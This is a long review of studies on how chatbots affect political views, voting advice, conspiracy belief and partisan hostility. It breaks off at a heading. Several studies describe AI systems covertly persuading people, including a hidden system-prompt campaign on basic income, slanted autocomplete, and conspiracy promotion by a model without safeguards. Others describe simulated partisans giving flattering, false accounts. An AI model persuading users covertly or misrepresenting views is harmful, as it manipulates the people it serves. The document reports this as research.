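For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 695 registered US voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo while Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee. The models were told to discuss the candidates' policies but were not told to persuade anyone. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after a conversation of five exchanges. A control group of 240 voters wrote down their political thoughts without using AI.

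All three models wrote more favourably about Biden, even to Trump supporters. Biden's average rose from 50.8 points to 52.4. If everyone had voted for the candidate they gave more points to, his lead would have grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The change in his lead looks much larger than the change in his average because a neutral participant who moves from 50 to 51 counts as a new Biden voter, and about a quarter of the neutral participants moved toward him. That change also compares people only with their own earlier answers. Measured against the control group, a conversation added 1.5 to 2.3 points for Biden, depending on the model. That effect is small, but in the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot trying to persuade people moved them only about 1.5 points on a similar scale.

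The models' political lean may not fully explain their effect on voters. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden of the three and had the smallest overall effect, though the differences between models could easily be due to chance. Llama 3 moved neutral voters the most but hardly moved Trump supporters, and some Trump supporters reacted to an obvious slant by backing Trump more firmly. Discussing policies with a well-informed partner might also change minds, whichever way the partner leans.

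*DeliberationBench* (2026) gives that idea some support. In the experiment, 4,088 people in the United States discussed 65 policy proposals with six newer models, which had only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners. Participants' views tended to move in the same direction as in deliberative polls, where citizens study an issue and discuss it with one another. The six models had similar effects. But participants' views also became more spread out, which the researchers had not expected, so a chat with an AI is not simply a substitute for a deliberative poll.

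Other evidence does suggest that a model's political lean influences voters. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025) randomly assigned US voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. The voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward that model's measured position.

Even a short historical account written by AI can slightly shift readers' opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 people in the United States short, factually accurate accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968, either from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. On related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, readers of GPT-4o's default version gave answers 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than Wikipedia's readers did.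 When the researchers told GPT-4o to frame the events in a liberal way, the difference doubled to 0.28.

The result for the default version is fragile because it was significant for the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The comparison also uses Wikipedia as the baseline, so it shows that the two sources have different effects but not which one is neutral. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell said the effects are modest but "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts.

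An operator can also give a chatbot a political lean and let users ask the questions. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. In this experiment, described earlier, people who noticed a bias shifted as much as those who didn't. The 299 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral version about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most used it like a search engine, and in 81% of first messages they simply asked what the topic was.

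In a second task, participants played a city mayor dividing leftover funds among four services, and nearly half asked the model for its opinion. Democrats who got the conservative version of the model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, such as safety or equality.

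On the two topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, so the liberal chatbot had no additional effect. The researchers suggest that partisans have no settled position on such little-known issues.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Many people also use AI to help them write, and a writing assistant can suggest opinions along with the wording. In an early test, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. A hidden prompt slanted its suggestions either for or against social media.

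*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) found that people who wrote with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to express the assistant's opinion in a survey afterwards. The researchers chose a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do, so an ordinary email assistant probably has less effect. They call this influence "latent persuasion", because a model that produces some views more often than others may shift opinions even if nobody designed it to.

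Two later experiments, with a total of 2,582 people, tested whether warning people about the assistant's bias helps. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Warning them before or after they wrote made no difference. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

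Warnings did make ChatGPT less persuasive, by up to 28%, in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. They may have worked better there because a chatbot presents an argument that people can answer, while autocomplete gives them less reason to argue. The people who were warned argued back more. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them took up much of the time writers would otherwise have spent forming their own ideas. They still felt in full control because they could edit the text.

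In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure the political subject came up. Outside a study, it comes up only if the user or the slanted chatbot raises it.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez and colleagues tested how well the second approach works, using a subtler method than Grok's sudden remarks about South Africa. They built a chatbot app with web search, voice and a choice between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences so that the new one would be personalized from the start.

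For the first four weeks, participants got used to the app by doing small paid tasks such as planning trips and checking claims. On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, the group of 632 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while the other two groups had a final conversation about autumn.

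Under the secret instruction, the chatbot was to argue for UBI with people who opposed it and against UBI with people who supported it. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, it was to add one or two sentences on UBI, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. A second AI model checked these additions and removed forced ones that came at the end of a reply.

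The researchers chose universal basic income to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, it has had supporters in both parties, and many everyday questions lead to it. An AI company might also want to promote it as an answer to job losses.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
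| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden arguments. The effect of the hidden arguments barely met the usual standard for statistical significance, and did so only because the researchers had planned to test for movement in one direction. The one-point change in support could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no sign of the build-up that Karell's remark about compounding would suggest.

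### Why so little got through

Four in ten participants with the hidden persuader never saw it mention UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see a mention, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home page. These changes nearly doubled the share who had seen a mention. They estimated that reaching the same share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

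On average, each person in this group had about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, and UBI came up in about two. These mentions were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 words about UBI in the open conversation. Most participants therefore probably read less about UBI in two months than they would have in a single open conversation.

How much of the small effect is due to people never hearing the argument? The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than the 60% who saw UBI mentioned, partly because some mentions, especially those meant to oppose UBI, hedged or began by praising it.) If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the whole average shift came from this half of the group:

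effect on people who heard the argument = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is twice the average effect but less than a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. If the hidden arguments had worked as well as the open conversation on everyone who heard them, the average shift would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18, more than five times what the researchers found. So the arguments were rare, and they had little effect on the people who heard them.

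Their brevity is one likely reason, given how much the number of factual claims seems to matter in open persuasion. More mentions did not obviously help. The third of people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further. That top third still averaged fewer than two arguments per person, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of 20 or 50.

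Timing is another reason, because participants gave their opinion immediately after the open conversation but might have seen a hidden argument weeks before the survey. The hidden persuader's effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations gave it a chance to bring up UBI within a day of the final survey, compared with 0.06 among those whose conversations did so within a week. The researchers did not plan this analysis, and people who discuss money just before a survey may differ from others, but the pattern is consistent with an effect that fades quickly.

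The tenfold gap would therefore probably shrink if both effects had a month to fade. In one of the British experiments described earlier, 36% to 42% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, which is four times the hidden persuader's average effect and about twice its effect on people who heard the argument. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks later that could have measured this, but cancelled it because the hidden persuader's effect was so small.

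An earlier test on the same app suggests that a hidden slant can persuade people fairly well once they are discussing the subject. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health and to give others a balanced account. They paid everyone to discuss the subject. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine. The researchers had not preregistered this test.

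### What users noticed

Even this restrained persuasive chatbot left users with a slightly worse impression. On a five-point scale, its users agreed more strongly than the control group that the app felt biased (by 0.12 points) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it, by about 0.14 points each.

Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial risk, because a company that persuades in secret could lose customers. However, the differences are small and barely statistically significant. Users of the hidden persuader trusted the app as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. Their payment of $4 a week depended on having at least ten conversations, so even dissatisfied users had a reason to keep using the app. The experiment shows that people liked the persuader a little less, but it doesn't show that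 they would have stopped using it.

A bolder persuader would probably lose more goodwill. People rated the open conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than the neutral chat about autumn, while they rated the hidden persuader 0.12 more biased. Velez and colleagues describe a dilemma for the operator: a company could raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would then notice more easily.

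### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably overstate how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary use, because they guarantee a conversation that rarely happens otherwise. On their app, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. A hidden campaign on abortion would have had far fewer chances to persuade people than one on universal basic income, and people's views would have been harder to change. People who raise politics also tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually firmer.

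*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion differently. AI models now out-persuade expert humans in studies, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use them, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of such persuasion working in the real world. This is some evidence against large effects, but a shift of one percentage point spread over millions of private conversations would be very hard to see in an election result.

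The field experiment is stronger evidence, and parts of its design favoured persuasion. The researchers paid people to use the app, picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and added features that created openings for persuasion, but the effect was tiny. This result is discouraging for a company that wants to change minds on one issue by quietly editing a system prompt.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could do more than that. They changed only the model's instructions, while a company could also train the model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. It could also slant answers on many subjects toward the left or right instead of pushing one policy. They expect that outsiders would detect a broad slant more easily, since it would alter many more answers. A broad slant also wouldn't depend on a particular topic coming up, because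 it could be applied to any political question.

Longer use might matter too, since participants had known the app for only four weeks before the persuasion began, and someone who has relied on the same assistant for years may trust it more. In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, personalised models changed how people sought advice and shared information, but the trial did not test political persuasion. The main study's participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive information. They were an unusual sample, with 51% registered Democrats, 16% registered Republicans and more regular voters than the electorate as a whole.

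The largest gap in the evidence concerns voters who bring up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that had to steer conversations toward its subject, so their results are little help in judging the effect of slanted answers to questions that people ask anyway. Only 0.74% of conversations on the app were about the midterms, or roughly one for every two participants in eight weeks. But the experiment ended five weeks before the vote, and the share of Claude conversations about elections rose about tenfold between late September and Election Day. When a voter asks about an unfamiliar ballot measure in the week of the election, the chatbot doesn't need to steer the conversation toward politics.

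## Can chatbots leave voters better informed and less hostile?

A voter who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar ballot measure in election week may simply learn what the measure would do. Researchers have tested chatbots as sources of political knowledge, as fact-checkers and as stand-ins for political opponents. Many of the results are encouraging, though several of the benefits disappeared within weeks.

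### Chatbot or search engine?

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared chatbots with internet search in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,147 UK residents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison, showing how much ratings change when people just answer twice.

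On the topics they researched, people came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less. Chatbot users learned about as much as search users and finished in 18 minutes instead of 20.

The estimate is less precise than "about as much" suggests. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved people's beliefs by 0.26, and chatbots improved them by 0.02 more than search did, with an uncertainty range of −0.09 to 0.13. Search could therefore be better by about a third of the 0.26 improvement, or chatbots by half of it. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences under 0.05 as negligible, but the range extends well past that in both directions.

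In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no detectable difference to what participants learned. This seems odd given the large effects in persuasion experiments, but the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts toward and away from the truth may have cancelled out in the average.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found similar results in two national US samples. People who used ChatGPT learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

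The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. Its evidence comes from short sessions in one country with models that are now old. Chatbots now search the web, and search engines now show AI summaries.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Some studies only ask people whether they learned anything. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting advice chatbot mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better, with a median answer of 5 out of 7. But the odds of reporting a larger gain were more than twice as high for people who used chatbots every day as for people who rarely or never did, so the answers may partly measure how much people like chatbots.

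The feeling of having learned can even be misleading. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. Participants who got political information from a chatbot were more confident and thought they had learned more than those who read the same content as a list, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

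Jaidka and colleagues studied whether people learn to check claims for themselves. They showed about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with false captions. One showed a 2020 pro-Trump parade in Ohio, shared as evidence that 200,000 Amish voters had registered in Pennsylvania in 2024. Some participants got no help, some got links and some got a written explanation. The rest talked with a chatbot that took them through the checks one at a time, such as comparing the picture with the caption and looking for the source, before it gave its verdict.

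The chatbot initially improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones the most, but only by 0.10 standard deviations. All three kinds of help made people slightly less willing to share false claims. A week later, when participants judged claims unaided, the chatbot's advantage had disappeared, and its users' performance had declined relative to the group that got no help. In India, this relative decline appeared even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that people had learned to trust the chatbot's verdicts rather than its method, though they did not test this directly.

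### Warning people before they meet a rumour

Corrections often come after people have accepted a false claim. *Prebunking* tries to prevent this by describing the claim and explaining what is wrong with it beforehand. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 5,432 registered US voters in the last twelve days before the 2024 presidential election.

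The warnings were about either non-citizens voting or errors in the voter rolls. Participants either read an AI-written warning as an article or discussed the same material with a chatbot. A control group got AI-written material on related but neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that made the claims the warnings addressed, including one about a lawsuit alleging that thousands of non-citizens had voted in Nevada.

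People who received the prebunking had less confidence in the rumours than the control group, and the difference remained one to three weeks later, when 4,385 participants answered again. Their confidence in other election rumours also fell. The warnings raised trust in the election too, but that effect was smaller after the vote. Linegar and colleagues think this is because people's trust depends heavily on whether their side won, which could hide a small effect of the warnings.

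Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. But only one participant in ten was in the article group, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Participants also saw the rumour right after the warning, while a real voter might see it weeks later or never see the warning.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Most trials of conspiracy dialogues follow the same steps. A participant names a conspiracy theory they believe and explains why. An AI model turns this into a statement, which the participant rates from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A chatbot then argues against the theory, responding to the participant's reasons, and the participant rates the statement again.

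In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), a study of 2,190 participants, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The effect was still there two months later, which is unusual in research on AI persuasion.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the procedure with 903 Americans whose belief in their theory initially averaged 81. Belief fell by 14.6 points among those who talked about their theory and by 1.4 points in a control group that talked about something else, such as cats and dogs. Among people who had leaned toward believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning toward disbelief, compared with 1.5% of the control group. A single message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation.

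Conspiracy theories about recent events are harder for a chatbot to counter, because it has few facts to work with. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and about 6 points compared with a list of the known facts.

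Across these trials, the average effect ranges from 7 points to roughly 16 (a 20% fall from a starting belief of 80). That compares well with other methods. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports a meta-analysis of many kinds of intervention in which even the better ones achieved only modest reductions.

The same small group of researchers ran most of the chatbot trials, so replication by others matters. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate Dutch and German team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) also found that the conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs. They concluded that this happens despite people knowing they are talking to an AI, not because of it.

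It is less clear whether debunking one conspiracy theory makes people more sceptical of the next. When police found a second gunman near Trump two months later, participants from the first debunking had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a Michigan church and found no such effect, although belief in conspiracy theories in general was about 3 points lower. The researchers preregistered the Kirk study but not the Trump one, so the Kirk study's weaker result deserves more weight.

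### Correction is also persuasion

A chatbot that talks someone out of a false belief does so on instructions from whoever runs it. In experiments on theories people were unsure about, Costello and colleagues found that chatbots could persuade people to believe a theory about as well as they could persuade them to doubt it. In one experiment, which used GPT-4o without its safeguards, participants thought the chatbot promoting the theory made better arguments and gave them more new information than the one arguing against it. The promoting chatbot also increased their trust in AI more.

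Two differences favoured the truth. Large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. And when a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell to about 6 points below where it had started, though this helps only those misled people who have the second conversation.

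One reply to the objection is that some persuasion is fair and some is not. Correction doesn't appear to require concealment. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points with the standard version of the AI, by 9.1 when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.6 when the AI was told to inform people without trying to persuade them. It fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. (Each comparison could have missed a difference of up to about half the standard effect.) People can check facts and answer arguments, so persuasion that relies on them is closer to teaching than to manipulation.

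But somebody still has to choose which beliefs need correcting, and in the conspiracy experiments the researchers did. When Costello and colleagues had an AI system check the theories that people were unsure about, it rated 91% false and 2% true, but the debunking chatbot had the same instructions for all of them. Arguing against a few true theories does little harm in a study, but if a chatbot with millions of users did it, it could help protect a real cover-up.

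Many election rumours are also partly true. One rumour in the experiment by Linegar and colleagues was that an audit had found thousands of dead people on New Mexico's voter rolls. Dead people can be on the rolls without anyone having voted in their names. A fair warning would therefore accept that the rolls contain errors and dispute only the conclusion that the errors changed a result. A voter who knows about the errors would have good reason to distrust a warning that also denied them.

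Chatbots can also adjust to how much is known about an event. In the days after the assassination attempt on Trump, the AI used less evidence than it did against older conspiracy theories, and more often pointed out how much was still unknown. Belief in a conspiracy fell, but trust in the official explanation didn't measurably rise, which was arguably the right outcome because there was no clear official explanation yet.

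*DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as its standard of comparison, so the standard doesn't depend on a company's view of the right answer. It suits policy disputes better than factual ones, since well-informed citizens can still be wrong about what happened. A poll's organisers also have to choose what information participants receive, so the standard still depends on someone's judgment.

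### Talking with a simulated opponent

People can know a lot about politics and still despise the other side. Contact between opponents may help, but many people avoid it. In an experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Americans chose between a three-minute political conversation with someone from the other party and time spent thinking about their own death. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as almost ten minutes of thinking about death, compared with five minutes when a chatbot played the opponent.

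The main study of both parties had 500 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans. They guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about the environment and buying green products, and rated their warmth toward that party from 0 to 100. After they talked for ten minutes with GPT-4o playing a typical member of that party, their guesses were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their warmth rose by 4.3 points.

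Everyone in that study had the conversation, so there was no control group. Participants may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find, or because they had just had a pleasant chat. People who make a wild guess the first time also tend to make a less extreme one the second time, with or without a chatbot.

A second experiment, with 679 Democrats, addresses some of these doubts. Those who talked with a "Republican" chatbot rated Republicans at 29 on average, while those who argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs, or played Space Invaders, rated them at 17. Chatting with an AI is evidently not enough by itself to produce warmer ratings. But the true effect may be smaller than this 12-point gap. After the researchers excluded people for reasons such as switching browser tabs, 198 were left in the political group and 244 and 237 in the others. If the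 groups started out equal in size, the political group may have lost more of the participants who disliked Republicans most.

In a third experiment, with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by almost 10 points more than the cats-and-dogs chat did. A week later the difference was 1 point, which could be due to chance, though a different analysis suggests that about a fifth of the effect remained.

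None of the controlled experiments on warmth included Republicans or tested whether people's guesses became more accurate. A test of behaviour included members of both parties. After discussing immigration with the simulated opponent, 67% of participants chose to talk with a real member of the other party rather than think about death for three minutes, compared with 61% of the control group.

### When the chatbot breaks with its party

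Another experiment, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied the chatbot's party and its opinions independently. Each of the 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans in the United States, picked an issue, stated their position, and then had a short conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot claimed to belong to either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a Republican chatbot that opposed them too.

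The researchers measured hostility as the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. The gap averaged 47.5 points at the start. The table shows how the gap changed compared with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their view.

| Chatbot's party | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own party | Comparison group | −3.1 |
| Other party | −5.3 | −3.0 |

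A chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with participants did the most to reduce the gap between their feelings toward the two parties, mainly by making them warmer toward the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced the gap mostly by making them cooler toward their own party, which is less clearly a benefit. The effect of an opposing-party chatbot that disagreed disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

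This experiment had no group that held a non-political conversation. An agreeable chat with one's own side might increase hostility, which would make the other groups look better by comparison. When 1,627 participants answered again at least a month later, the effects on warmth had disappeared. The conversations hadn't measurably changed people's positions on the issue, even at the time.

### Does the simulation resemble real opponents?

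The chatbots in *Synthetic Contact* exaggerated the differences between Republicans and Democrats. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more concern for the environment when shopping, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and real Democrats 4.1, while the Republican chatbot averaged 3.1 and the Democratic chatbot 4.6.

Democrats still learned something, because their guesses about Republicans were less accurate than the chatbot. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, while the Democratic chatbot was off by more than half a standard deviation. Republicans' guesses nevertheless became more accurate. Perhaps individual guesses had been too high or too low and the chatbot brought them closer together, or perhaps people did better on a second attempt. The study had no control group, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

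A more serious problem is that a chatbot could reduce hostility by giving people a flattering but false account of their opponents. The researchers told the chatbots that broke with their party to agree with the participant, whatever real members of that party think. Afterward, participants believed that the other party's views were about 11 points closer to their own, on a 100-point scale, than the comparison group did. The study did not test whether that impression was correct.

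AI can also help real opponents talk to each other. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) tested an assistant that suggested rewordings before a participant sent a message. The participant could use, edit or ignore the suggestion. The suggestions improved the conversations and made people more committed to treating opponents' views with respect. Participants also heard the other side's views from a real person instead of relying on an AI's account of them. But this method requires two opponents who are willing to talk, and many people would strongly prefer not to.

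## Should a chatbot tell people whom to vote for?

Many European voters use websites called *voting advice applications* to find the party closest to their views. Voters enter their opinions on policy, and the site compares them with the parties' positions using a published formula. A chatbot can also try to match voters with parties in an ordinary conversation, but researchers, regulators and companies disagree about whether it should.

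### How the Wahl-O-Mat works

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), a state body, is one of the most widely used of these tools. Marschall and Schrenk explain that users respond to 38 statements, such as one that the government should lower value-added tax. They can agree, disagree, choose "neutral" or skip the statement.

About three months before an election, 20 to 25 young voters meet and draft 80 to 100 statements with help from experts, according to *In use millions of times*, an account by 3pc, the agency that designed the website. The parties answer them, and political scientists check the answers and ask parties to revise any that look inconsistent. A second workshop then chooses the 38 statements that best cover the main issues and divide the parties.

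The scoring can be done by hand. bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) gives two points when the user and the party take the same position, one when only one of them is neutral, and none when they disagree. Statements the user marks as important count double, and skipped ones don't count. In bpb's worked example, the user skips two statements and marks seven as important, so the maximum score is 36 × 2 + 7 × 2 = 86 points. The closest of four parties gets 54 points (62.8%), and the next gets 49 (57.0%).

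Marschall and Schrenk describe the result as information, not just a recommendation. That distinction probably matters little to someone who votes for whichever party tops the list. But a voter who doubts the result can check every step, including what each party answered.

The tools have weaknesses too, since a user who doesn't understand a statement may guess. Journalists for IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* filled in StemWijzer, the Dutch equivalent, twice while pretending not to understand the term for asylum seekers who have exhausted their appeals. They answered that one question differently each time, and different parties appeared in the final list.

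### What a chatbot adds and what it hides

A chatbot can explain the term, start from the issues the voter cares about instead of 38 that somebody else chose, and discuss tactics, which a policy-matching formula doesn't account for. The Los Angeles Democrat who asked Claude how to stop Spencer Pratt wanted tactical advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Pratt lost and that both of the candidates she was choosing between advanced to the general election.

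Voting advice applications mostly help people who need little help, because their heaviest users are young, highly educated and very interested in politics. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, argue that chatbots could reach other voters too, because millions of people already have one on their phones.

A voter who relies on a chatbot loses the ability to check the result. A chatbot has no published formula, and the parties have not sent it their answers. Its information about them comes from training text and perhaps a web search. It can give reasons for its choice, but nobody can confirm that those reasons produced it. Researchers can still compare its advice with that of a method they understand, as Atkinson and Saproza did.

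### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

Their data came from a survey taken after Germany's 2025 federal election. People had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, and had rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only these answers, twenty voters at a time, and told it to name the party each person should vote for.

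To judge the advice, they calculated how well each voter *i* agreed with each party on the three issues:

agreement = −(sum over the issues of importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

A score of zero means perfect agreement, and larger gaps on more important issues push the score further below zero. The party positions came from a 2024 survey in which political scientists placed Europe's parties on matching scales. Atkinson and Saproza call the party with the highest score the "expert model" recommendation, which stands in for what a voting advice application would have suggested.

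Here is the calculation for an invented voter and two invented parties:

| Issue | Importance to voter | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes (11 = lower taxes, fewer services) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Immigration (11 = restrict it) | 3 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Climate (11 = growth comes first) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Party A = −(5 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 4 × 1) = −24

Party B = −(5 × 4 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 5) = −43

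Party A is the better match, despite the large gap on immigration. If the voter instead rated immigration 5 and the other two issues 2, Party A would score −29 and Party B −23, so the recommendation would switch to Party B. Gemini did not have this formula, so it had to determine how to weigh the answers and use its own information about the parties.

Just under 70% of Gemini's recommendations matched the expert model's. For just over half of the voters, Gemini picked a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. For about a third, it picked the same party, and for about 12%, it picked a more distant one.

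The comparison with people's actual votes makes Gemini look better than it should, though. The test scores a party only on the three issues, while voters could choose for any reason. The expert model always picks the party with the highest score, so by this measure it can never do worse than the voter. The "improvement" for half the sample is therefore partly due to people not voting on three issues alone.

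Pensions, housing, defence and the war in Ukraine are missing, as are the candidates' competence and the parties' records in office. Atkinson and Saproza mention that the outgoing coalition damaged the reputation of one of its members, the pro-business FDP. A voter who agreed with the FDP on taxes but blamed it for the government's collapse had a good reason to vote for another party.

### The tilt toward the AfD

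Gemini and the expert model worked from the same three issues, so missing issues cannot explain why they disagreed. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% for the expert model. About 15% of the sample had voted for the AfD. Gemini almost never recommended two smaller parties, the far-left Die Linke and the BSW, which is hard to place on a left-right scale. Die Linke got under 2% of Gemini's recommendations and 5% of the expert model's.

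When Gemini and the expert model recommended different parties, the two parties were usually on the same side of politics. Gemini's additional AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the expert model matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the FDP. Gemini recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the people whom only the expert model matched with Die Linke.

Atkinson and Saproza can only guess why. The AfD gets a lot of news coverage, so it may appear more often in the training text than the smaller parties do. Gemini may also rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would make the AfD look like the closer match for someone who wants less immigration. Or Gemini may match people with the party that most clearly takes their side, rather than the nearest one. A person at 8 on the immigration scale is closer to a party at 7 than to one at 11, but a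 model that matches this way would choose the party at 11.

In a repeat of the whole test, 15% of voters got a different recommendation, but each party's total share of recommendations was practically the same. Chance therefore affects which party an individual is told to vote for, but it doesn't explain the tilt.

The study covers only one model. In real conversations, few people give a chatbot numbered positions and weights, and a chatbot with memory may draw on earlier conversations.

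### The Dutch warning

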